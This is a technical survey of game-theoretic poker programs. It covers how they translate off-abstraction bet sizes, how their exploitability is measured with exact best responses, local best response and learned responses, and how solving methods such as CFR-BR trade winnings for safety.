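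A program can also try to make the real pot match the pot in its abstract game again by changing the size of its own next bet. Polaris, the University of Alberta's program, did this, but at first it sometimes turned a call into a small raise. When two copies of the program played each other, each could answer the other's correction with another raise until one folded or both were all-in. In one Leduc test, keeping every call a call reduced the loss to a best response from 1.634 chips per hand to 0.710. The program also has to record each adjusted bet as the abstract bet it chose, or it may look up replies for a different sequence of bets.

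Adding a bet of ten times the pot closed part of the gap between a pot-sized bet and all-in. This made the abstract game 68% larger but reduced Polaris's loss from 12,252 to 451 mbb/g against the opponent that ignored its cards. Schnizlein still regarded the extra bet as a stopgap.

### The pseudo-harmonic mapping

Soft translation removes the sharp boundary, but its formula doesn't ensure that the program calls as often as it should. *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2013) introduced the *pseudo-harmonic mapping*, a rule that does ensure this in simple poker games.

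The rule follows from the game with a single bet. Measure all bets as fractions of the pot, and let $x$ be a real bet between abstract bets $A$ and $B$. The stored strategy calls $A$ with probability $1/(1+A)$ and $B$ with probability $1/(1+B)$. If the program reads $x$ as $A$ with probability $f$ and as $B$ otherwise, it calls at the right rate when

$$\frac{f}{1+A}+\frac{1-f}{1+B}=\frac{1}{1+x}$$

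Subtracting $1/(1+B)$ from both sides gives

$$f\,\frac{B-A}{(1+A)(1+B)}=\frac{B-x}{(1+x)(1+B)}$$

and therefore

$$f=\frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)}$$

For example, if the abstract bets are one and four times the pot and the opponent bets twice the pot, then $f=(2\times2)/(3\times3)=4/9$. The program calls with probability $\tfrac49\times\tfrac12+\tfrac59\times\tfrac15=\tfrac13$, which is correct for a bet of twice the pot. Soft translation would give each reading a probability of 1/2 and call 35% of the time. The two rules give similar calling frequencies here because the abstract bets are close together.

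They differ much more when the gap is wider. The table uses the earlier bet of 99 chips into a pot of 10, with abstract bets of 10 and 1,000. The last column shows the bettor's average winnings with a winning hand.

| Translation rule | Chance of reading 99 as 10 | How often the program calls | Average winnings, chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, by ratio | 100% | 50% | 59.5 |
| Random, by distance | 91% | 46% | 55.1 |
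| Soft | 51% | 26% | 35.5 |
| Pseudo-harmonic | 17% | 9% | 19.1 |

Only the pseudo-harmonic mapping keeps the bettor's winnings below the 19.9 chips they could earn against perfect play. In this game, it corrects the calling rate exactly for any bet. In full poker, players can also raise, and later cards can change who is ahead, so the formula is only an approximation.

Ganzfried and Sandholm also set out conditions, or axioms, that a sensible mapping should satisfy:

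- the program reads a bet equal to $A$ or $B$ as itself;
- as the bet grows from $A$ to $B$, the chance of reading it as $A$ never rises;
- multiplying the pot and every bet by the same number leaves the probabilities unchanged;
- a small change in the real bet changes the probabilities only slightly;
- a small change in $A$ or $B$ also changes them only slightly.

Hard translation fails the fourth condition, since raising a bet from 99 to 101 can change which abstract bet it is read as. The last condition matters because designers choose the abstract bets somewhat arbitrarily. Soft translation fails this last condition when the smaller abstract bet is close to zero. Suppose the opponent bets 1% of the pot and the larger abstract bet is pot-sized. If the smaller option is a check, which counts as zero, soft translation always reads the bet as pot-sized. If the smaller option is a bet of 0.5%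 of the pot, soft translation reads the bet as the smaller one 99% of the time. The pseudo-harmonic mapping picks the smaller option about 98% of the time when it is a check and 99% when it is the 0.5% bet.

A mapping can satisfy all five axioms and still be easy to exploit. The distance-based rule satisfies them, but in the table it lets the bettor win nearly as much as hard translation does. Ganzfried later noted that a mapping that was very highly exploitable in several games also satisfied them. The better argument for the pseudo-harmonic mapping is its measured performance. Ganzfried and Sandholm found that it was significantly less exploitable than earlier mappings in simplified games. It also performed about as well as they did against programs from the 2012 competition, so it added protection with little loss in ordinary play.

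### Why a bad action can improve an abstraction

Ganzfried and Sandholm showed that adding suboptimal actions to an abstraction or leaving out optimal ones can improve the result, so keeping only the bets that a perfect player would make can be a mistake.

The earlier game with two rows and four columns can illustrate both effects without any translation. The column player's optimal strategy mixes columns c and d and never uses b. When the abstraction allowed only c, the row player always chose A, and its exploitability was 5.33.

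Adding the suboptimal column b reduces the exploitability to 2.06. Then removing the optimal column c, so that only b is left, lowers it to 0.33. Column b helps because, like the missing column d, it gives the row player a much higher payoff for B than for A. The abstraction needs to include some action that punishes A, even if a perfect opponent would use a different one.

The same reasoning applies to bet sizes. A perfect opponent may never make a certain bet, but if the program handles that bet badly, a real opponent has good reason to make it. A list of optimal bets doesn't identify these gaps, so designers also need to check how the program would respond to each bet they leave out.

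### What translation cannot fix

Every translation rule chooses among replies the program has already stored. Suppose the program's strategy is to call a small bet and fold to a very large one, but the right reply to a medium-sized bet is to raise. If the program picks randomly between its stored replies, it will sometimes call and sometimes fold, but never raise. Schnizlein and colleagues acknowledge that the stored replies may all be wrong. They also warn that blending replies can have unpredictable results, because the probabilities in an equilibrium strategy are set precisely for one particular game.

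Translation also leaves the program with the wrong pot size for the rest of the hand. If the abstract game includes bets of 10,000 and 15,000 and the opponent bets 12,000, the program will misjudge what it must pay to continue, whichever of the two sizes it picks. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives this example and describes soft translation as a superficial fix for a serious problem.

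This caused expensive mistakes in 2015, when Claudico, a program that used the pseudo-harmonic mapping, played 80,000 hands against four leading professionals. Ganzfried, who helped build Claudico, describes one hand in which it held an ace and a four of the same suit and had put in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips before the flop. It had translated the opponent's raise into a smaller one, so it acted as if it had put in only about 7,000, and it folded. Calling would have been profitable with about a 25% chance of winning, and Claudico had about a 33% chance against the opponent's pair of nines.

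In another hand, the opponent raised on the flop by slightly less than the smallest raise in Claudico's abstract game. The mapping had about a 3% chance of treating this raise as a call, and it did. Claudico then played as if the pot were much smaller than it was. On the turn, it folded a strong hand to an all-in bet after putting in about three quarters of its chips.

After the match, Ganzfried reviewed both hands with Doug Polk, one of the professionals, and they agreed that Claudico's folds would have been reasonable if the real pot had matched the one in its abstract game. Each misreading was unlikely, but Polk considered translation errors the program's biggest weakness, because opponents who knew about them could keep making the bets that caused them. A different mapping or better-chosen bet sizes might have avoided these two mistakes. But an abstract game small enough to solve still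 has wide gaps between its bet sizes, and any bet that falls in a gap can give the program the wrong pot size. Claudico could correct the pot size on the river, where it computed a new strategy during play, but on the three earlier rounds it had to keep using the wrong one.

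## How exploitable abstraction-based poker programs have been

Until 2011, teams could compare full-size poker programs only by playing them against one another. It then became practical to calculate exploitability exactly for limit hold'em, and at the end of 2016 a simple method gave a lower bound on exploitability for no-limit hold'em. In both games, programs that played each other nearly evenly lost far more to an opponent that knew their strategies.

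### An exact calculation for limit hold'em

A player who knows an opponent's fixed strategy can find the best response by working backwards from the game's possible endings and picking the best action at each decision. The ordinary method visits every state once, which would take about ten years for limit hold'em, even at three billion states per second. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (2011), Johanson, Waugh and colleagues used four shortcuts to reduce the computation to 76 processor-days.

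The main one is to walk through the game as an onlooker would see it, with the bets and public cards visible but the private cards hidden. Many different states look the same to an onlooker. Each group of such states is a *public state*, and the public states form a much smaller tree. On the way down this tree, the calculation carries a list of probabilities, one for each hand the evaluated player might hold. Each is the probability that the player's strategy would take the actions so far with that hand. On the way back up, it carries a list of values, one for each hand the responder might hold.

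Kuhn's three-card game is small enough to follow by hand. The honest player II bets or calls only with the 3, so if player I bets, II's probabilities of folding with the 1, 2 and 3 are $(1, 1, 0)$, and the probabilities of calling are $(0, 0, 1)$. These two lists are enough to calculate what a bet earns on average with each card player I might hold, which is $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, 1)$ for the 1, 2 and 3. Passing, and then folding to any bet, earns $(-1, 0, 1)$. Taking the larger number for each card gives $(-\tfrac12, 0, 1)$, which averages to the 1/6 of a chip that a best response wins.

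In hold'em the lists have up to 1,326 entries. The ordinary method looks up the same probabilities again for each of the responder's hands, while a walk through the public tree looks them up once. Lookups are slow when a strategy takes up many gigabytes of disk, and Johanson and colleagues estimate that looking them up only once made the calculation about 110 times faster by itself.

The second shortcut speeds up showdowns. With five public cards on the table, each player could have any of 1,081 hands, so checking every combination takes over a million comparisons. Instead, the calculation sorts the hands by strength and moves up the list from the weakest, keeping running totals of the probability that the opponent's hand is weaker, equal or stronger. The two players can't hold the same card, so it subtracts the opposing hands that contain either of the responder's cards, then adds back the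 one hand that contains both, which it has subtracted twice. This gives the same answer 7.7 times faster.

The third shortcut uses the symmetry between suits, which makes the tree 21.5 times smaller. This works only if the strategy under evaluation plays equivalent hands identically. Finally, the parts of the tree that begin at the flop don't affect one another, so separate processors can work on them. The first round of betting can reach the flop in seven ways, and there are 1,755 strategically different flops, which makes 24,570 parts for the two seats. Each takes about four and a half minutes, so 72 processors can finish in just over a day, and the result is exact apart from rounding.

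### The 2010 competition and finer abstractions

Johanson and colleagues measured the exploitability of seven entries from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with help from the programs' developers. The table also gives each program's result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked entry. All figures are in mbb/g.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (runoff entry) | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
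| Hyperborean (bankroll entry) | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Johanson and colleagues say the first five programs performed similarly in the tournament. GS6 did somewhat worse than the rest, but the other four were within 7 mbb/g of one another against Rockhopper. Rockhopper was more than twice as exploitable as either version of Hyperborean. PULPO never randomized, which made it easy to exploit, yet it won the event that ranked programs by total winnings.

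All seven programs were less exploitable than one that always folds, which loses 750 mbb/g, or one that always calls, which can lose 1,163 mbb/g. The least exploitable of them could still lose 135 mbb/g, more than two and a half times what a strong professional aims to win. An opponent would be unlikely to win that much without knowing the program's whole strategy in advance.

Johanson and colleagues used the same calculation to test whether a finer abstraction could give a more exploitable strategy in full-size hold'em, as Waugh and colleagues had found in Leduc. They built a series of abstractions with percentile buckets, dividing hands into 5, 6, 8, 10 and 12 groups at each stage. The ten-group version split each of the five groups in two, and the twelve-group version did the same to the six, so both were true refinements. Exploitability fell steadily, though not by much, as the number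 of groups grew. It also fell as the abstraction grew under four different ways of grouping hands, with diminishing returns.

This is good evidence that the problem was uncommon in the abstractions that limit hold'em teams used. It is weaker evidence about refinement in general, since only two of the comparisons in the percentile series were between an abstraction and a strict refinement of it. A larger abstract game also did not always reduce exploitability when other things changed. Exploitability in the full game could rise while the solver was still improving its strategy within the abstract game.

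### Limit hold'em without abstraction

The 2015 solution of limit hold'em, a program called Cepheus, did not need lossy abstraction. Bowling and colleagues merged only hands that differ by a swap of suits. The game they solved still had more than 350 times as many information sets as the largest simplified version anyone had solved by 2012.

Storing the strategy and the regrets as four-byte numbers would have taken 262 terabytes. Bowling and colleagues rounded the numbers to integers and compressed them by about 13 to 1. They found that the strategy from the latest iteration was less exploitable than the average, so they discarded the average. They spread the remaining 10.9 terabytes over the disks of 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. The computers loaded one part of the game at a time, updated it and saved it again. After 1,579 iterations, which took 68.5 days and 900 core-years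 of computing, Cepheus's exploitability was 0.986 mbb/g, as measured by the accelerated best-response calculation.

Measuring the two seats separately also narrowed the range for the value of the game. The dealer, who posts the small blind, wins between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g if both players play perfectly.

Bowling and colleagues then had Cepheus play two million games against each of several older programs from the University of Alberta. The table compares the programs' losses in these matches with their losses to a best response.

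| Program | Loss to a best response, mbb/g | Loss to Cepheus, mbb/g |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris 2007 | 275.9 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

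Polaris narrowly beat professional players in 2008 with a strategy that was exploitable for 235 mbb/g. Hyperborean 2009 was almost twice as exploitable, but it lost slightly less to Cepheus than Polaris did. Hyperborean's developers used *strategy grafting*, which solves a large abstraction in separate fragments. This let them use a much finer abstraction than they could have solved in one piece, but it gave no guarantee on exploitability.

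The last two programs in the table used the same abstract game. CFR-BR, which solved that game against an unrestricted opponent, was about a third as exploitable as Hyperborean 2011, but the two lost about the same amount to Cepheus. As in Kuhn's game, results against even a near-perfect player are a poor measure of exploitability. Shorter matches are even less informative, because a match of 100,000 games has a margin of error of 31 mbb/g, larger than Cepheus's advantage over any program in the table.

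### A lower bound for no-limit hold'em

The no-limit game is far too large for an exact calculation of exploitability, even with all four shortcuts. Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling introduced *Local Best Response* (LBR) in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. LBR uses full knowledge of the opponent's strategy to play a simple counter-strategy. Because it follows the rules of poker, it cannot win more on average than a best response would, so its average winnings are a lower bound on the opponent's exploitability.

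LBR keeps track of the opponent's *range*, the probability that the opponent has each possible hand. At first, every hand that doesn't include one of LBR's own cards is equally likely. When the opponent takes an action $a$ in public state $s$, LBR looks up how often the opponent's strategy $\sigma$ takes that action with each hand $h$. It then updates the range $\pi$ by Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(h) \leftarrow \frac{\pi(h)\,\sigma(s,h,a)}{\sum_{h'}\pi(h')\,\sigma(s,h',a)}$$

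This step involves no card abstraction, so the range is exact.

To choose its own action, LBR looks one move ahead. It assumes that the opponent may fold in reply, but that otherwise both players will check or call until the end. Let $P$ be the size of the pot, $c$ the cost of calling and $w$ LBR's chance of winning against the current range. Folding counts as zero, and calling is worth

$$U(\text{call}) = wP-(1-w)c$$

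For a raise of $a$ chips, LBR also works out the probability $f$ that the opponent folds, and its chance $w'$ of winning against the hands that don't fold. The raise is worth

$$U(a) = fP+(1-f)\left[w'(P+a)-(1-w')(c+a)\right]$$

LBR picks whichever action has the highest value.

Suppose the pot is 10 chips in the last round, and the opponent is equally likely to have a strong, medium or weak hand. LBR can beat only the weak one. The opponent's strategy checks 20% of the time with the strong hand, always with the medium one and 80% of the time with the weak one. If the opponent checks, its range is therefore 10% strong, 50% medium and 40% weak, so checking is worth $0.4\times10=4$ chips to LBR. If LBR bets 10 chips instead, the opponent always folds the weak hand, folds the medium hand 80% of the time and never folds the strong one. It folds 80% of the time overall, so the bet is worth $0.8\times10-0.2\times10=6$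 chips, and LBR bluffs because this is more than it would get by checking.

LBR often bets too soon because it looks only one move ahead. For example, the best plan against a program that always calls is to wait for the last card and then go all-in with any hand that wins more than half the time, which earns 50 big blinds per game with stacks of 200. LBR earned only 34 because it went all-in as soon as it was ahead. When Lisý and Bowling made LBR check and call through the first two rounds, it earned 49.

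LBR then played against two versions of Hyperborean and against Slumbot and Act1, which finished second and third in the 2016 competition. All four programs grouped cards into buckets and limited the bet sizes. The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb/g when it was allowed different sets of actions. The "56 bets" are all-in and 55 other sizes, from a twentieth of the pot to about 95 times the pot.

| LBR's actions | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
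|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold and call only | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| Fold, call, pot and all-in, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 bets, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| 56 bets, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

At 97.5% confidence, every program tested was exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb/g, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. Yet in that year's competition, every match between the top three programs was decided by less than 24 mbb/g. Slumbot beat Act1 there, although LBR's best result was higher against Slumbot than against Act1. The test did not include the competition's winner, Baby Tartanian8.

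These losses are many times larger than those in limit hold'em, partly because a player can lose at most 24 big blinds in one limit game but 200 in the no-limit game. LBR also won hundreds of mbb/g when it could only call or fold, so the programs lost chips even when LBR never bet or raised.

### How much comes from cards and how much from bets

Lisý and Bowling knew which bet sizes Hyperborean used, so they restricted LBR to those sizes. Hyperborean never had to translate a bet, so any loss came from the way it handled cards. LBR still won 4,743 mbb/g from the 2013 version and 4,789 from the 2014 version. Allowing LBR all 56 bets increased its winnings by about 7% against the 2013 version and not at all against the 2014 version.

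A much larger program took the opposite approach, keeping every card distinct but limiting its abstract game to folding, calling, pot-sized bets and going all-in. To save memory, it played with stacks of 100 big blinds instead of 200.

| Opponent of the program with no card abstraction | Opponent's winnings, mbb/g |
|---|---|
| LBR, using only the program's own bet sizes | −536 |
| Exact best response, using only the program's own bet sizes | 90 |
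| LBR with 56 bets, against hard translation | 2,403 |
| LBR with 56 bets, against soft translation | 1,981 ± 224 |

The program was hard to exploit while bets stayed inside the abstraction, but when LBR made bets outside it, the program lost more than twice as much as a player who always folds, even with soft translation. Against hard translation, LBR won 1,849 mbb/g using only the smallest legal bet, bets of two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in, instead of all 56 bets.

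Either grouping hands or limiting bet sizes was therefore enough by itself to make a program more exploitable than one that always folds. It was also hard to avoid both with a fixed amount of memory, because keeping all the cards distinct left room for very few bet sizes, and adding bet sizes meant grouping more hands.

Lisý and Bowling conclude that card abstraction accounts for considerably more of the exploitability than bet abstraction. Their results for Hyperborean suggest this but don't establish how much more. Both sets of figures are lower bounds, and LBR may come closer to the true figure in one case than in the other. The program with full card information also had half as many chips to lose. The losses from card abstraction also include the effect of solving each program against an opponent who used the same buckets, an effect that was large in limit hold'em.

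LBR has other limits as a measure. Its result against Slumbot rose from 763 to 3,763 mbb/g when the only change was that it waited until the third round to bet. A low score can mean that LBR played badly rather than that the program played well. For example, LBR lost by 536 mbb/g to a program with a known weakness. LBR also requires information about how the opponent would play every possible hand, so the program's developer has to cooperate. However, because LBR computes nothing in advance, it also works on programs that calculate their strategy during play, such as DeepStack, on which researchers later used it.

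### Learning to exploit a program

If one player's strategy is fixed, the other player faces a single-agent problem, so a program can learn an approximate best response by trial and error, without the poker-specific rules built into LBR. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) combines this learning with a search through possible continuations of the game. Before simulating each continuation, the method draws the opponent's hidden cards from the exact range. A neural network estimates which actions are promising and how much each position is worth, and it trains on the search results.

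The method was first tested where the exact exploitability was known. In several small games, it found at least 94.9% of the exploitability of approximate equilibrium strategies. Against a player that acted at random in limit hold'em, it found about 90% of the exploitability, compared with 65% for LBR.

Against a reconstruction of the 2016 version of Slumbot, the learned response won 1,259 mbb/g using only folds, calls, pot-sized bets and all-in bets. This is more than LBR won when it could bet in every round, but less than a third of the 4,020 mbb/g that LBR won with the same four actions when it had to wait until later rounds to bet. With this simple rule from people who understood poker, LBR won more than the general method used by Timbers and colleagues, which took far more computing, with 128 specialized processors generating games and four more training the network.

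Estimates of exploitability can depend heavily on how the response is trained, as results from the board game Go show. Timbers and colleagues tested two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself. Their learned response won about 20% of its games against one version and 40% against the other. When they instead trained it against weakened copies of AlphaZero and gradually increased the copies' strength, its win rate rose to around 90%. AlphaZero had not changed, so the earlier results had greatly understated its exploitability.

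### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The competition ended in 2018, and the figures for its programs are now dated. In 2026 Slumbot was still a common benchmark, but some newer programs use no fixed card or bet abstraction, and others calculate their strategies during play. No one has calculated the exact exploitability of a program that plays full no-limit hold'em, and most evaluations still rely on matches.

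*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) offers a standard opponent for such matches, a program made by a company that sells poker training software. The program beat Slumbot by 194 mbb/g. The benchmark corrects for luck, so it needs about a tenth as many hands as an ordinary match. The program plays close to an equilibrium and doesn't adapt, so matches against it reveal outright mistakes but not reasonable actions taken too often, a limit Provost and colleagues acknowledge. They think the language models they tested are probably highly exploitable because the models randomize too little, but they didn't measure this. The best of those models, GPT-5.3, lost to the program by 160 mbb/g in March 2026.

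Outside poker, researchers have used both kinds of approximate best response. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program for Liar's Poker, a bidding game in which players can bluff about hidden digits. A player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units per round. Learned opponents won about 1 unit per round from an early version of Solly, but only about 0.25 from later ones. The drop suggests that Solly improved, but the learners may also have become worse at finding its remaining flaws. In the three-player version, one learner played against two copies of Solly. The minimax theorem covers only two players, so there is no game value to compare that result with.

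*PokaiTrainer* (2026) applies a local best response to competitive Pokémon, a battle game in which both sides choose moves at the same time. At each decision, the opponent sees the program's probabilities and picks the best reply according to a fixed evaluation. On a scale from −1 to 1, this opponent gained an average of only 0.0004 per decision when the program followed its computed probabilities, but 0.117 when the program always took its most likely action. A version with a different search method did as well as its rivals against fixed opponents, but the local best response could exploit it however it chose its moves. These gains rely on the program's own model of the game, so they don't reveal errors in that model.

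The newest measurement for no-limit hold'em comes from Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games*. They trained a neural network through self-play for four days on a single graphics processor. For each situation, the network learns several bell-shaped distributions of bet sizes and how often to use each, rather than choosing from a fixed list of bets. It also doesn't group cards into buckets. Over 900,000 hands against the current version of Slumbot, it won 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/g, a statistical tie.

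LBR lost 1,623 ± 159 mbb/g to the network, whereas it had won thousands of mbb/g from the card-abstracted programs of 2016. This is encouraging, because the network avoids both of the weaknesses that LBR exploited in older programs. But LBR also lost to the program with no card abstraction until it used bets outside that program's list, and its results depend heavily on when it is allowed to bet. LBR gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so its loss doesn't rule out a large weakness. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026), by the same researchers, reports exact exploitability for small games but win rates for large games such as Battleship.

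## How strong an opponent to assume when solving

The designer of an abstract game can assume an opponent with a coarser or finer abstraction than the player's own. This choice affects how exploitable the resulting strategy is, how much it wins from ordinary opponents and how much memory the solver needs.

### Overfitting to the abstract game

The longer CFR runs, the closer its strategy comes to an equilibrium of the abstract game. In 2011 Johanson and colleagues saved strategies at different points in a run and measured their exploitability in full limit hold'em. Exploitability in the full game fell quickly at first and then slowly rose, while exploitability in the abstract game kept falling. They called this *overfitting*, the machine-learning term for a system that keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data.

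*Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) reports exploitability for two abstractions with about 57 million information sets each. With ten perfect-recall buckets, exploitability fell to 277 mbb/g after 45 minutes, then rose to 305. With 9,000 imperfect-recall buckets, it fell to 241 within the first hour, then rose to 289.

The earlier game with two rows and four columns shows how this can happen. Suppose the abstraction leaves the column player only column c, against which row A earns 8 and row B earns 5. CFR chooses each row with probability 1/2 in the first iteration, then chooses A in every later iteration. After $T$ iterations, its average strategy picks B with probability $1/(2T)$.

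| Iterations | Probability of B | Loss compared with the best row in the abstract game | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.50 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 3.83 |
| 10 | 1/20 | 0.15 | 5.03 |
| In the limit | 0 | 0 | 5.33 |

Each iteration removes a little more of row B, which is a mistake against c but the only protection against the missing column d.

Stopping the solver early would help a little, but nothing measured inside the abstract game shows when to stop. Even the least exploitable strategy the solver reaches may be far more exploitable than the best one the abstraction allows. In the ten-bucket case, the abstraction can represent a strategy that is exploitable for only about 93 mbb/g.

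### Changing the payoffs or the probabilities

Some deliberately false payoffs made the resulting strategies slightly less exploitable. For the 2008 match against professionals, the University of Alberta team wanted Polaris to have some aggressive strategies, so they ran CFR on games with false payoffs, called *tilts*. In one tilt, the winner of a pot received 7% extra. The resulting strategy was exploitable for 227.5 mbb/g in the real game, compared with 235.3 mbb/g for the strategy computed with true payoffs in the same abstraction.

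Johanson and colleagues then varied the winner's bonus from −25% to 25% in a smaller abstraction. Exploitability was 267.2 mbb/g with no bonus and 261.2 mbb/g with a 4% bonus. They suggested that the tilt might mask some of the errors caused by abstraction, but did not test this. The reduction is only about 2%, so tilts are more useful as evidence that an abstract equilibrium is not the best strategy available than as a way to reduce exploitability.

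Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh (2012), in *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, changed the solved strategy instead. *Thresholding* removes every action whose probability is below a cutoff and rescales the rest. *Purification* keeps only the most likely action. They reasoned that small probabilities may reflect quirks of the abstraction or a solver that has not fully converged.

A thresholding cutoff of 0.15 reduced the exploitability of GS6, one of the 2010 competition programs, from 463.6 to 318.5 mbb/g. The same cutoff raised the exploitability of a Hyperborean strategy from 235.2 to 258.5, and purification raised it to 437.2. Ganzfried and colleagues suggest that rounding helps most when the abstraction is coarse. Too much rounding removes the randomness that hides a player's cards. A designer therefore can't rely on thresholding without measuring the result in the full game.

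### Learning against a best response

Overfitting occurs because the opponent in the abstract game can't punish certain mistakes. The theorem by Waugh and colleagues implies that solving against an opponent with no abstraction gives the least exploitable strategy the player's own abstraction can express. In limit hold'em, storing such an opponent for CFR would take 140 terabytes. CFR-BR, an algorithm by Johanson and colleagues, gets the same result with about one gigabyte for the opponent by replacing the opponent's stored strategy with a best response.

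In the simplest version, the opponent begins each iteration by computing a best response, in the full game, to the player's current strategy. The player then uses CFR within its own abstraction to update its regrets against that response.

In the game with two rows and four columns, the row player again starts by choosing A and B equally often. The opponent's best response is d. B earns more against d, so the row player switches to B. The opponent's best response is now c, against which A earns more. The opponent keeps alternating between columns where B earns more and columns where A earns more, and the row player's average strategy approaches the optimal one, which picks B with probability 8/9.

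The general argument is short. Let $\sigma_1^t$ be the player's strategy in iteration $t$, $\sigma_2^t$ the best response to it, and $\bar\sigma_1$ and $\bar\sigma_2$ the averages over $T$ iterations. If the player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{\sigma_2\in\Sigma_2} u_1(\bar\sigma_1,\sigma_2) &\ge \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min_{\sigma_2\in\Sigma_2}u_1(\sigma_1^t,\sigma_2) \\
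&= \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_1(\sigma_1^t,\sigma_2^t) \\
&\ge \max_{\sigma_1\in\Sigma_1^{\alpha}}u_1(\sigma_1,\bar\sigma_2)-\varepsilon \\
&\ge \max_{\sigma_1\in\Sigma_1^{\alpha}}\min_{\sigma_2\in\Sigma_2}u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)-\varepsilon
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line holds because one reply to the average can't do more damage than a separate best reply to each strategy. The second holds because the opponent did play those best replies. The third is the definition of regret, and the fourth replaces $\bar\sigma_2$ with the worst possible opponent. The player's average strategy therefore comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best guarantee its abstraction allows. With perfect recall, CFR's usual regret bound applies to $\varepsilon$, counting only the abstracted player's information sets.

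This version is still impractical because each best response in limit hold'em takes 76 processor-days. Johanson and colleagues therefore split the game into a *trunk*, which covers the early rounds, and the subgames that follow it. In each iteration, the algorithm draws one set of public cards and visits only the subgame that follows from them. It computes the opponent's best response in that subgame, then discards it. In the trunk, where a best response would require values from every subgame, the opponent learns by CFR instead. The player still converges, with high probability, to the best strategy in its abstraction.

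The amount of memory the opponent needs depends heavily on where the trunk ends. If the trunk covers only the first round, the opponent needs 57 gigabytes on a computer with 48 processor cores, nearly all of it for subgames. It needs 1.07 gigabytes if the trunk covers two rounds, and 360 gigabytes if the trunk covers three.

Johanson and colleagues first tested CFR-BR on a two-round version of hold'em, small enough for ordinary CFR to store an unabstracted opponent. CFR-BR reached the same exploitability as CFR did against that opponent. The table compares CFR-BR with the usual method, in which both players use the abstraction. All figures are in mbb/g.

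| Game | Player's abstraction | Both players abstracted | CFR-BR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-round hold'em | 5 buckets, perfect recall | 143.9 | 81.3 |
| Two-round hold'em | 570 buckets, imperfect recall | 102.9 | 25.4 |
| Limit hold'em | 10 buckets, perfect recall | 305.0 | 92.6 |
| Limit hold'em | 9,000 buckets, imperfect recall | 289.3 | 60.7 |

Even with a very coarse abstraction of two buckets per round and 96,056 information sets, CFR-BR produced a strategy that was less exploitable than five of the seven 2010 competition programs that researchers had measured. The strategy was exploitable for 218.5 mbb/g and could fit on a floppy disk. A lack of memory for their own strategies therefore does not explain most of those programs' exploitability.

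CFR-BR can't make up for distinctions that the player's abstraction lacks. In 2012 Johanson ran it on an abstraction that kept all strategically distinct hands separate until the river, where it grouped them into about two million buckets. The run took roughly two terabytes of memory and reached an exploitability of 26.6 mbb/g. Johanson's group concluded that abstraction at that scale would not reach their target of 1 mbb/g.

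The safer strategies also won less in ordinary matches. In limit hold'em, CFR-BR strategies lost to CFR strategies from the same abstraction by 17 to 26 mbb/g. This is expected because an equilibrium of the abstract game at least ties with every other strategy in that game. CFR-BR gives up some winnings there to guard against attacks that an abstracted opponent can't make.

### Dividing memory between the two players

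A best response is the strongest opponent a designer can assume. Bard and colleagues tested this and weaker assumptions with twelve strategies in limit hold'em. The player had 5, 8 or 12 buckets in the first round, and each bucket split into the same number again in every later round. The assumed opponent had 5, 8 or 12 buckets, or the full game. CFR-BR produced the strategies for full-game opponents, and CFR produced the rest. The first table gives exploitability in mbb/g.

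| Player's buckets | Opponent has 5 | Opponent has 8 | Opponent has 12 | Opponent has full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 317.1 | 283.4 | 234.4 | 122.4 |
| 8 | 379.7 | 312.8 | 255.8 | 101.3 |
| 12 | 435.8 | 378.9 | 289.2 | 87.3 |

The second gives average winnings in mbb/g over matches of 200 million games against the nine strategies computed by CFR.

| Player's buckets | Opponent has 5 | Opponent has 8 | Opponent has 12 | Opponent has full game |
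|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −16.2 | −16.8 | −19.7 | −37.6 |
| 8 | +0.7 | +0.3 | −2.0 | −23.1 |
| 12 | +19.0 | +18.9 | +15.8 | −11.5 |

Assuming a stronger opponent lowered both exploitability and winnings in every row. Giving the player more buckets raised winnings in every column, but also raised exploitability unless the opponent had the full game. The most exploitable of the twelve strategies won the most on average. The least exploitable strategy lost by 2 mbb/g to the strategy with 5 buckets on each side, which needed only 140 megabytes to compute.

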